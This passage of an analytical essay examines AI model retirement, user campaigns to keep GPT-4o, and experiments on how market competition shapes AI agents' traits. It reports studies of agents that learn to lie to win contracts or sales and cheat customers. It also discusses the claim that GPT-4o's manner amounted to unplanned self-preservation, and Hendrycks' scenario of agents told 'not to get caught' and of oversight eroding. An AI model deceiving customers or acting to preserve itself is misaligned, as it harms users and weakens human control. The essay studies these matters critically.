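By this rule, the company spends most of its time with a model that it would drop if moving were free. This is a mild and temporary form of entrenchment. The rule also shows why the five-month cohort figures are weak evidence about whether customers eventually leave. If every customer had the costs in the first example, all of them would still be using the model at month five and none at month seven. A researcher who stopped at month five might conclude that they would never leave.

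In practice, new models arrive in jumps, so a company that expects a big release next month should probably wait for it. Few companies know S before they have tried to move, and even fewer know r. Switching costs may also grow as a company builds more around its model. But if they grow by a fixed amount each month, the best interval between moves stays the same, because the growth adds the same amount to the average monthly cost whenever the company moves.

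### When the provider ends the arrangement

Customers who rent a model can't keep it indefinitely. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months' for specialized variants, such as coding or chat models. It may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it can retire any model sooner for safety or legal reasons. Some customers may be able to keep a model running after its official shutdown by arranging dedicated computing capacity.

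The table shows how long five of OpenAI's models would last under the shutdown dates it had announced by August 2026.

| Model version | Version date | Scheduled shutdown | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 13, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 29 months |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 22 months |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months |
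| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |

OpenAI scheduled all five shutdowns for the same autumn, so the newer versions were bound to have shorter lives, and the falling figures don't prove that model lifetimes are shrinking. They do give a sense of scale, though. If a company adopted GPT-5 on its first day and its monthly loss from staying grew by $3,000 each month, it would want to keep the model beyond 16 months only if moving cost more than $384,000.

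A retirement isn't necessarily very expensive, even for a company above that line. With a switching cost of $960,000, the company would ideally stay for about 25 months, at an average cost of $76,000 a month. If a retirement forces it to leave after 16 months, the average rises to $84,000, or 11% more. The company may still struggle to find the $960,000 nine months early. But a company that adopts a model late in its life may get only the notice period before it has to pay for another move.

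Providers can also cut off a particular customer. On August 28, 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. Two weeks earlier, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which by then also owned xAI, had bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other Musk companies had broken them. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end access on November 12, giving Cursor the longest notice the contract provided for, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

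Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, played down the damage, saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Truell had an obvious interest in giving a low number, and the models' share of revenue may have been different. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*.

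The market analysis firm IDC (2026) thought that the decision had turned access to models into a competitive weapon, since it would have removed a leading rival to Codex, OpenAI's coding product. AI Central reports an earlier case in June 2025, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On November 12 it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the deal includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their output, and that Grok Build will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including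 Astra. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and OpenAI has not explained why it reversed its decision.

The cut-off didn't happen, so we don't know how many of Cursor's users would have picked another model from the same menu and how many would have followed OpenAI's models to Codex. The split would have been a good test of whether programmers were more attached to the model or to the tool. The dispute does show that a customer that can easily switch models can still lose one at short notice, and that a product offering several models can soften the loss for its users.

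### Short-lived models and lasting products

Cursor kept operating through a change of owner and then a change of name. ChatGPT has lasted longer and gone through more models. OpenAI launched it in late 2022 with GPT-3.5, but by April 2025 most of its 500 million weekly users were using a later model, GPT-4o.

Users of ChatGPT don't have to do anything when OpenAI replaces a model. They open the same app, and their saved conversations and memories are still there. Most of what discourages them from moving to a rival is tied to the product, so it does little to protect the model from being replaced. It may even make it easier for OpenAI to retire a model, since users who dislike the new one would have to give up the rest of the product to avoid it. ChatGPT's growth doesn't prove that its users are locked in, because many of them may simply like it.

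A company that builds on models directly and has pinned a dated version may resist even an upgrade from the same provider. But if it connects through a router, it may find a rival's model only slightly harder to adopt than the provider's own successor. Such a company is more attached to the version than to the provider, while most ChatGPT users probably care more about the product than about which version it runs. The clearest exceptions are the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

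## Can users keep a model in service against its developer's plan?

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu without warning. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had lost a workflow they relied on, and others said they had lost a companion. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people's workflows depended on had been a mistake.

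GPT-4o came back within days, but only as an option for paying users, and GPT-5 remained the default. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. Posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than during the August protest, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision again.

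### One name, several versions

Besides ChatGPT, OpenAI offered GPT-4o through its API, which let developers connect their own software to the model. The API had several versions under that name, with different end dates.

| Form of GPT-4o | Who could use it | Notice given | Announced end of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option in ChatGPT | Paying users | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Developers | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
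| Dated version of May 2024 | Developers | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| Dated versions of August and November 2024 | Developers | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o slightly longer, until April 3, inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions.

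The second row of the table mattered most to the campaign. In March 2025 OpenAI said that chatgpt-4o-latest gave developers the updated GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, and that it planned to bring the same improvements to a dated version. Wu found that it never did, so the newest dated version is from November 2024. The GPT-4o that people used in 2025 therefore became unavailable in February 2026, although older GPT-4o versions stayed on sale. One developer complained in *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that those older versions behaved differently.

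OpenAI is also giving only three months' notice before shutting down the last two dated versions, half its normal minimum. By the end of October, a user had started a thread on OpenAI's forum to object.

### What does the 0.1% figure measure?

OpenAI gave two reasons for the February retirement. Its newer models had improved in the ways GPT-4o's users had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say which users it had counted.

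The number of people involved depends on whether OpenAI's 0.1% refers to all users or only subscribers. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% of all users would be about 700,000 people a day. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so if about 5% of users had a subscription, those 700,000 people would be 2% of subscribers. If OpenAI counted only subscribers, 0.1% would be about 35,000 people.

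A daily figure also misses people who used GPT-4o occasionally. If 700,000 people chose it each day, and each did so two days a week, about 2.45 million different people would have used it in a week.

Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o had to select it, because the newer model opened by default. Those who only mildly preferred GPT-4o may not have bothered. The figure therefore counts people who had access and cared enough to switch, and undercounts those who liked GPT-4o better.

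Campaigners also objected that OpenAI had been diverting their conversations. In September 2025 the company announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. This would have directly lowered the usage figure for GPT-4o if OpenAI counted the answers the model produced. But OpenAI wrote of users "choosing" GPT-4o, which suggests that it counted selections. In that case, the diversion could have lowered the figure only by giving users less reason to select GPT-4o.

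### Who protested, and why?

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. About 6% did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories.

Neither percentage measures how ChatGPT's users in general felt. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all were in English, and the hashtag selected people who already supported the campaign. Lai adds that people who post in public may exaggerate their grief or anger for effect.

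Lai also argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" used the language of rights 52% of the time, compared with about 15% of other posts. But only 31 posts contained such words, and people who write "forced" may be more inclined to write about rights anyway.

Wu's sample is broader, covering eight months of posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned GPT-4o's manner or the quality of its answers, 28% said no alternative was as good, and 11% mentioned personalized help or a shared history of working together. A post could count towards two reasons. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, sorted the posts. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, using one human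 coder and 200 posts.

Both studies found more attachment to the model than dependence on it for work, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar expressions of loss from Japanese users. But sampling from a hashtag probably exaggerates the difference, because a company with a broken workflow can write to OpenAI, move to the API or buy another product, and has little reason to post on X for months. People who had found a good replacement would also have stopped posting, which may be why only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

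### What kept GPT-4o in service?

OpenAI later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

Cancellations may well have worried OpenAI, though its explanation did not mention them. The company restored GPT-4o only to paying users, but the cost of serving free users could also explain that. Before the second retirement, several users on OpenAI's forum threatened to leave, and one said they had already cancelled a subscription.

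It is hard to tell whether users are loyal to a model because of its manner or out of habit, since people who have talked to a chatbot for a year get used to how it talks. Campaigners called the newer GPT models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes in its title that they had less empathy. A blind test could help to tell these explanations apart. If newcomers also preferred GPT-4o to its successors, its manner would explain much of the loyalty, but if only long-standing users did, habit would be the better explanation.

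Only some of GPT-4o's supporters can have been entrenched, in the sense of wanting a newer model but being unable to rebuild their work around it easily. Others stayed because they thought GPT-4o was the best companion available.

OpenAI gave way in August but not in February, when the protest was larger, so protest alone does not explain its decisions. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese article from October 2026, reports that Altman said in August that OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to keep the older models. By February, having restored GPT-4o, the company knew how many people chose it when they had the option, which it could not have learned from angry posts.

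Even on the larger reading of the 0.1% figure, the subscriptions at stake were a small part of OpenAI's business. If 700,000 people paying $20 a month all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $42 million a quarter, about 0.6% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI could not have known in August 2025 that the number was so low.

OpenAI had also changed the replacement. It said users' feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, giving them a better personality, more support for creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The campaign may therefore have influenced later models for longer than it kept GPT-4o available. People dispute how much of GPT-4o's manner the newer models kept, and many campaigners thought they had kept very little.

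Users delayed GPT-4o's retirement by protesting. Without the protest, it would presumably have stayed off the model menu in August 2025, but subscribers could use it for about six more months, roughly the notice OpenAI normally promises developers. OpenAI still decided who got access, which model opened by default, which conversations went to other models and when the arrangement ended. Users had enough influence to make OpenAI postpone its plan, but it went ahead once it had usage figures and a replacement it was satisfied with.

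### Did the model's own answers encourage the campaign?

Some researchers see the campaign as a kind of unplanned self-preservation. As VentureBeat summarizes the argument, training on human feedback gave GPT-4o a soothing manner, people who felt soothed used it more, and they then became more likely to defend it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon took the campaign as evidence that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned." He said he hoped it would die soon, though he later apologized for the phrasing.

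This argument depends only on people having liked GPT-4o. Viewers campaign to save cancelled television series without any urging from the shows. The claim that people protested because GPT-4o's answers urged them to resist its retirement is much stronger.

To test this claim, researchers would need conversations that took place before each protest and in which the user had not asked for help with a petition or complaint. They could count how often GPT-4o brought up its retirement, expressed a wish to continue or suggested that the user object, then give other models the same messages and compare the answers. Even if GPT-4o encouraged resistance more often, they would have to show that users who received such answers protested more than similar users who did not receive them. A more convincing test would randomly assign users to one of two chatbots that differ only in how they respond when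 a user mentions that the chatbot will be retired.

The public evidence falls well short of that. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which shows only that the model wrote about its end when asked. On OpenAI's forum, a user who wanted to save GPT-4o posted text presented as coming from the model. Most of it was a checklist for developers moving to a newer model.

OpenAI has the conversation records and could study them. Outsiders can no longer test the version that ChatGPT used, but they can put the same questions to the dated versions from 2024 until January 14, 2027.

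### Keeping the weights

A developer can preserve a model without letting anyone use it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to interview each model at retirement and keep a report with the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI developers, but that access to old models remained an unsolved problem.

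A model in storage has no users, so it has disappeared from the market, but Anthropic can bring it back because the weights have not been deleted. The company retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number, according to the announcement quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*. A model with few users can therefore be expensive per user to keep in service, whereas Anthropic describes preserving the weights as a low-cost step.

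Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that all paying users can still use it. Anthropic cited user demand, safety considerations and uncertainty about the moral status of AI models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also lists the loss to users who value a particular model among the downsides of retirement. So users' wishes can help keep a model in use after its official retirement, but in this case the developer agreed with them.

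GPT-4o's supporters have gradually asked for less. A petition to keep the model available had almost 21,000 signatures when OpenAI switched it off in ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*, and 23,930 by October 11, 2026, according to ITHome. Another petition, from early February, asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research, but had only 472 signatures by October. In July a coalition called opensource4o asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence letting anyone use them or, failing that, a public promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October.

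The coalition argued that OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Families have filed lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, a harm that none of those categories covers.

OpenAI could not fully retire a model after publishing its weights, because it could not delete the copies that other people had downloaded. One member of OpenAI's forum used both GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights, every day. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, but not a copy of gpt-oss-20b stored on the user's own computer.

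Even if a large model's weights are published, someone must pay for the costly hardware needed to run it. If no company or group of volunteers does, the model may survive only as files that nobody uses. Publication would also remove a safeguard, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that people run themselves. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days because it controlled the service.

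## Can competition produce traits that nobody wanted?

GPT-4o's manner won it defenders, but we can't tell from its history whether competition produced that manner, because nobody can rerun the market with different prices or users. But researchers can run small artificial markets many times, changing the rules each time. Several groups have done this since 2025 and found unwanted traits spreading, including wrong answers and false sales claims. Only some of these experiments involve selection among agents. In the others, researchers trained a single model further or had a single agent rewrite its own instructions.

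### A market of twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which only an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, could evolve. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each run began with 20 agents, whose prompts were variations on a two-sentence description of an arithmetic service. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers turned off the model's extended thinking, so agents could work through the problem only by writing the steps in their replies.

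Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other instead charged them 1 unit for each token of output. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. Its replacement received an altered copy of the prompt of a randomly chosen agent among the five most profitable survivors.

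Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the altered copies, following an instruction that mentioned neither profit nor accuracy. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and kept no memory, so none of them could adapt to the market.

In the market with fines, an agent that is right with probability a earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − a) per round, so it must be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37% of the time and lost about 215 units a round, which would bankrupt a typical agent in five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the first agents used about 309.

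A third, neutral condition had no payments. Two randomly chosen agents left each round, and altered copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. This condition shows how far copying alone shifts the average, which is the transmission term in Price's equation. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, and the table gives averages over those runs. A lineage is a founding agent and all the descendants of its prompt.

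| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Lineages left out of 20 | Largest lineage's share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Each market produced more of what it rewarded, but charging for tokens also nearly eliminated correct answers, although no rule penalized them. Late prompts in the market with fines included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. One late prompt in the token market began, "You are a silent calculator".

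The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but with only ten runs, it is too large to ignore. Rewriting a bare prompt may tend to add advice, which leads to longer working and better answers. Copying could therefore explain part of the rise from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. It probably explains less than the neutral figures suggest, because the neutral condition replaced two agents a round, while the market with fines replaced only 0.74. Agents in the market with fines did not end up using significantly more tokens than neutral ones, so their longer answers can't be attributed to selection. The evidence from the token market is clearer, because accuracy and token use both fell there even though copying, if anything, pushed them up.

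In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. If the payment rule had then changed, these populations would have had little variety beyond what new rewriting supplied.

### Traits that move together

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because correct answers tended to be long. The correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it. A model without hidden reasoning has to write out intermediate steps to multiply five-digit numbers reliably, and prompts that banned explanations prevented it from doing so.

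Biologists call this side effect a correlated response. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold described it in 1983 with the equation

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in each trait's average over one generation. β is the strength of selection on each trait with the other traits held fixed. G is a table of the traits' inherited variances and covariances, so it records how far they vary together.

Suppose the first trait is token use and the second is accuracy. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The market selects against token use with a strength of −0.5 and ignores accuracy. Then

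Δz₁ = 1 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.5

Δz₂ = 0.8 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0 = −0.4

Accuracy falls four-fifths as far as token use, even though nothing selects against accuracy directly. Buyers could hold accuracy steady by rewarding it with a strength of 0.4, but they would lose most of the saving in tokens, because token use would then fall by only 0.18.

These numbers are only illustrative. The 0.82 correlation describes how the agents behaved, but G covers only the variation that copies inherit, which Pilgrim and colleagues did not estimate. G also changes over generations, for example when lineages die out.

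Hannan and Freeman argued that when competition favors reliable organizations, it also favors organizations that resist change. The same could happen with AI agents, but nobody seems to have measured whether reliability and resistance to change vary together in them.

The arithmetic experiment used one model and one type of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some of the settings after a pilot. An agent with a calculator could give short, correct answers, which would weaken the correlation. The choice of model may matter too. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about donating resources and the top half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o.

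### Training on an audience's approval

A model can also pick up unwanted traits without competing against other agents for survival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to please simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

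For each source text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers with different backgrounds, and the message most of them preferred became a training example. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

The readers chose between messages, and their choices changed a single model, so Dalla Riva would call this development rather than selection. The process is more like the training on thumbs-up ratings that preceded GPT-4o's sycophantic update than a market where agents go bankrupt.

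The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50% to 57.5% of comparisons. Qwen's social media posts improved the most on this measure, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In sales, the second method raised Llama's win rate to 55.9% and its rate of misrepresentation from 2.3% to 2.6%. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not give the material. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the second method.

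El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which make small changes sound large. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% with the first method, from about nine pitches to 15 out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

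The simulated readers predicted people's tastes fairly well. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time. When El and Zou gave the simulated readers only demographic details such as age and income, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, by an average of 18% and 19%. But disinformation in the campaign statements did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so the harm depended partly on how the readers were simulated.

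Neither the people nor the simulated readers received the product or dealt with the seller again. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know a claim is false and penalize it.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. A junior developer can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer can build it in ten days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' public statements, and an auditor, who compared those statements with the facts.

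Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the bidders. After a session, one bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. This was self-revision rather than selection, because no agent went out of business and successful agents were not copied.

Most of the dishonesty was present before the revision. Bidders with no instructions about deception made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of sessions before it, depending on the model, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of turns that contained a falsehood rose more, from 36–64% to 48–78%, and win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

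The low initial win rates make these gains hard to interpret. The client was told to choose one of two bidders, yet before the revision neither bidder won more than 10% of the time.

In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues told some bidders to win without lying. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, but it and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders that revised their instructions without guidance. The general instructions in this test still permitted deception, which may have weakened the instruction not to lie. The comparison therefore can't show how honest bidders would have done.

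The researchers also tested whether instructions revised in one scenario worked in nine others. Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won every time when guided to deceive, while Qwen3-Max won 67% of the time when guided to be honest. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace once a population has adopted it. A single revision by one of two bidders can't establish that. Testing it would require following a population of deceptive bidders over many generations, with a few honest ones introduced to see whether they spread.

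The client also never received the work. A bidder that promised a website in 14 days and needed 21 won the contract and suffered no consequences.

### Users who can leave

Other simulations model customers who learn from experience and switch. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users asked six models factual questions. After each answer, the user's preference for that model changed depending on whether the answer was correct. A seventh model joined after 100 steps, and the simulation ran for another 100. The models stayed fixed, so any shift in their market shares was selection among model versions, without copying.

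Qwen3, the strongest model, received 52% of questions in the first half and 58% in the second when it was available from the start. When it arrived halfway through, it received only 36% in the second half. Kimi K2.5, the second strongest, received 29% of questions both before and after Qwen3's late arrival, but only about 15% when Qwen3 was available from the start.

An early start therefore seems to have nearly doubled Kimi's share, because users had had many good experiences with Kimi and few with the newcomer. They could switch freely, so this isn't entrenchment as defined here.

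Kim and colleagues also conclude that a new model struggles to win its fair share of a concentrated market, but their figures give this little support. DeepSeek V3.2 received 12.0% of questions when it arrived late in a market that Qwen3 dominated. When DeepSeek was there first and Qwen3 arrived late, DeepSeek received 11.6% in the second half. Both figures are close to the 13% that its benchmark score suggests. The simulation had only ten users, and Kim and colleagues report no repeat runs, so small differences mean little. The researchers have not yet checked the simulated rankings against real usage.

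They measure retention as the share of a user's next choices, after first trying a model, that go to the same model. This is stricter than the measure behind the OpenRouter cohorts, which counted any later return.

### Which mistakes can buyers see?

In the trial by Kim and colleagues, simulated users always learned whether an answer was correct, while nobody checked answers in the token market. Real buyers are usually somewhere in between. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone who pays for tax advice may never learn that it was poor.

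The figures from the arithmetic experiment give a rough idea of how much checking would be enough. Suppose sellers pay for tokens and buyers check a share q of the answers, with a fine F for each error they find. An agent like the final ones in the market with fines is right 94% of the time and uses 443 tokens. One like the final ones in the token market is right 10% of the time and uses 160. Their average costs per answer are

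careful agent: 443 + 0.06qF

terse agent: 160 + 0.90qF

The careful agent is cheaper to run when qF, the share of answers checked times the fine, is above about 337. To reach that level, buyers would have to check about two-thirds of the answers with a fine of 500, but only 7% with a fine of 5,000. Both agents would need more than the original 100 units per answer to survive. Nobody has run this market, though Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing one that prices both traits.

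The token market is most like the situation of a company that rents a model and sells its answers at a flat price. Every token reduces the company's profit, and a bad answer costs it nothing unless a customer notices. A provider that charges by the token has a different incentive, since longer answers bring in more revenue.

Credence goods are what economists call services whose quality buyers can't judge, sometimes even after receiving them. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for them in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four customers. Each customer had a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 units and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either kind.

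If customers can see which treatment they receive, they can protect themselves by comparing profit margins. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 unit either way, so the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. But the customers, played by GPT-5.1, looked at how low prices were and ignored margins. Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew most customers into the market, yet sellers kept cheating unless their instructions told them to care about other people's outcomes. Letting customers see the treatment or recognize sellers from earlier rounds did not reliably help.

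*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a 2025 simulation of an AI labour market, treats reputation as a way to discipline agents, but in Erlei and Meub's repeated markets it had little effect on sellers' honesty. Making sellers liable worked better. In single-round markets, requiring sellers to solve the customer's problem brought every customer into the market, although sellers could still overcharge. Sellers who attracted no customers stayed in the market, so Erlei and Meub studied competition without selection.

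*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish sound machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. This is a mathematical result about machines with assumed properties, not a forecast.

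Competition can also work in users' favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives conditions under which a user can do as well with several flawed models as with one that perfectly serves the user's goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to the user's own. If one shopping assistant favours expensive brands and another favours cheap ones to the same degree, their biases cancel out. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many different users and finds that it needs stronger conditions when providers can't tailor their models to each user. The argument would not help if competition pushed every provider in the same direction, as the charge for tokens did to the arithmetic agents, because biases in the same direction can't cancel out.

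None of these experiments selected for resistance to replacement. In the arithmetic market, a prompt could keep an agent in business only by reducing its fines or token costs. Kim and colleagues' users could switch freely. El and Zou's models faced no threat of replacement, and neither did Ying and colleagues' bidders. Researchers could test for such selection by starting with two kinds of agent, one that keeps customers' records in a format any rival can read and one that makes those records hard to move. If the second kind spread even when its answers were slightly worse, that would be evidence that a market can select for resistance to replacement.

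## Do developers control which traits survive?

In the artificial markets, researchers set the payment rules and then left the agents alone, but commercial developers intervene repeatedly. A developer trains and tests a model, decides whether to release it and can withdraw it later, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update of April 2025. This seems to give developers control over which traits survive. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether competition takes that control away.

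### Why competition might favour selfish systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. The paper therefore concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

Commercial AI seems to meet the basic conditions for selection because it has variation, inheritance and unequal success. Hendrycks tells a story, which he labels speculative, about how competition could then weaken the limits people place on agents. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, plus a few profitable things the law-abiding agent can't, so it does slightly better over time and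 other companies copy it. Competition could weaken oversight in the same way. A company whose agent has needed no correction for a year can save money by no longer checking its work, while a competitor that keeps checking has higher costs.

Hendrycks acknowledges that the advantage an AI agent gains by breaking the law depends on the penalty, since his agents risk getting caught only where the fine doesn't exceed the profit. His argument is therefore strongest where enforcement is weak or customers can't see what an agent did.

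He thinks careful developers can't solve the problem by themselves, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete theirs. His optimistic scenario depends on one trustworthy laboratory dominating AI the way Google dominates search, which he considers highly improbable. He proposes designing agents' motives carefully, constraining what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

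"Selfish" has a broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. So a system can be selfish without wanting anything. This definition makes it easier to believe that competition favours selfish systems, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming, because it covers hard-to-interpret coding assistants as well as agents that resist being switched off.

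### The case for domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that the basic conditions for selection are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, and it has mostly produced obedient animals.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical biological evolution, variation comes from small random changes, and offspring inherit their traits only from their parents. AI developers make changes on purpose, sometimes replace a whole design at once and borrow ideas from competitors, so a product can inherit traits from several lineages. Most importantly, engineers can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more an evolving population is directed by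 intelligent planning, the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind selection produces.

The point about tangled descent is weaker for publicly downloadable models, whose family trees Laufer and colleagues were able to trace.

Human Progress explains that domestication means control over reproduction. Breeders put down dogs that attack people, or at least don't let them breed. They have also bred some dogs for aggression towards other animals, so the outcome depends on what breeders want. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most roam.

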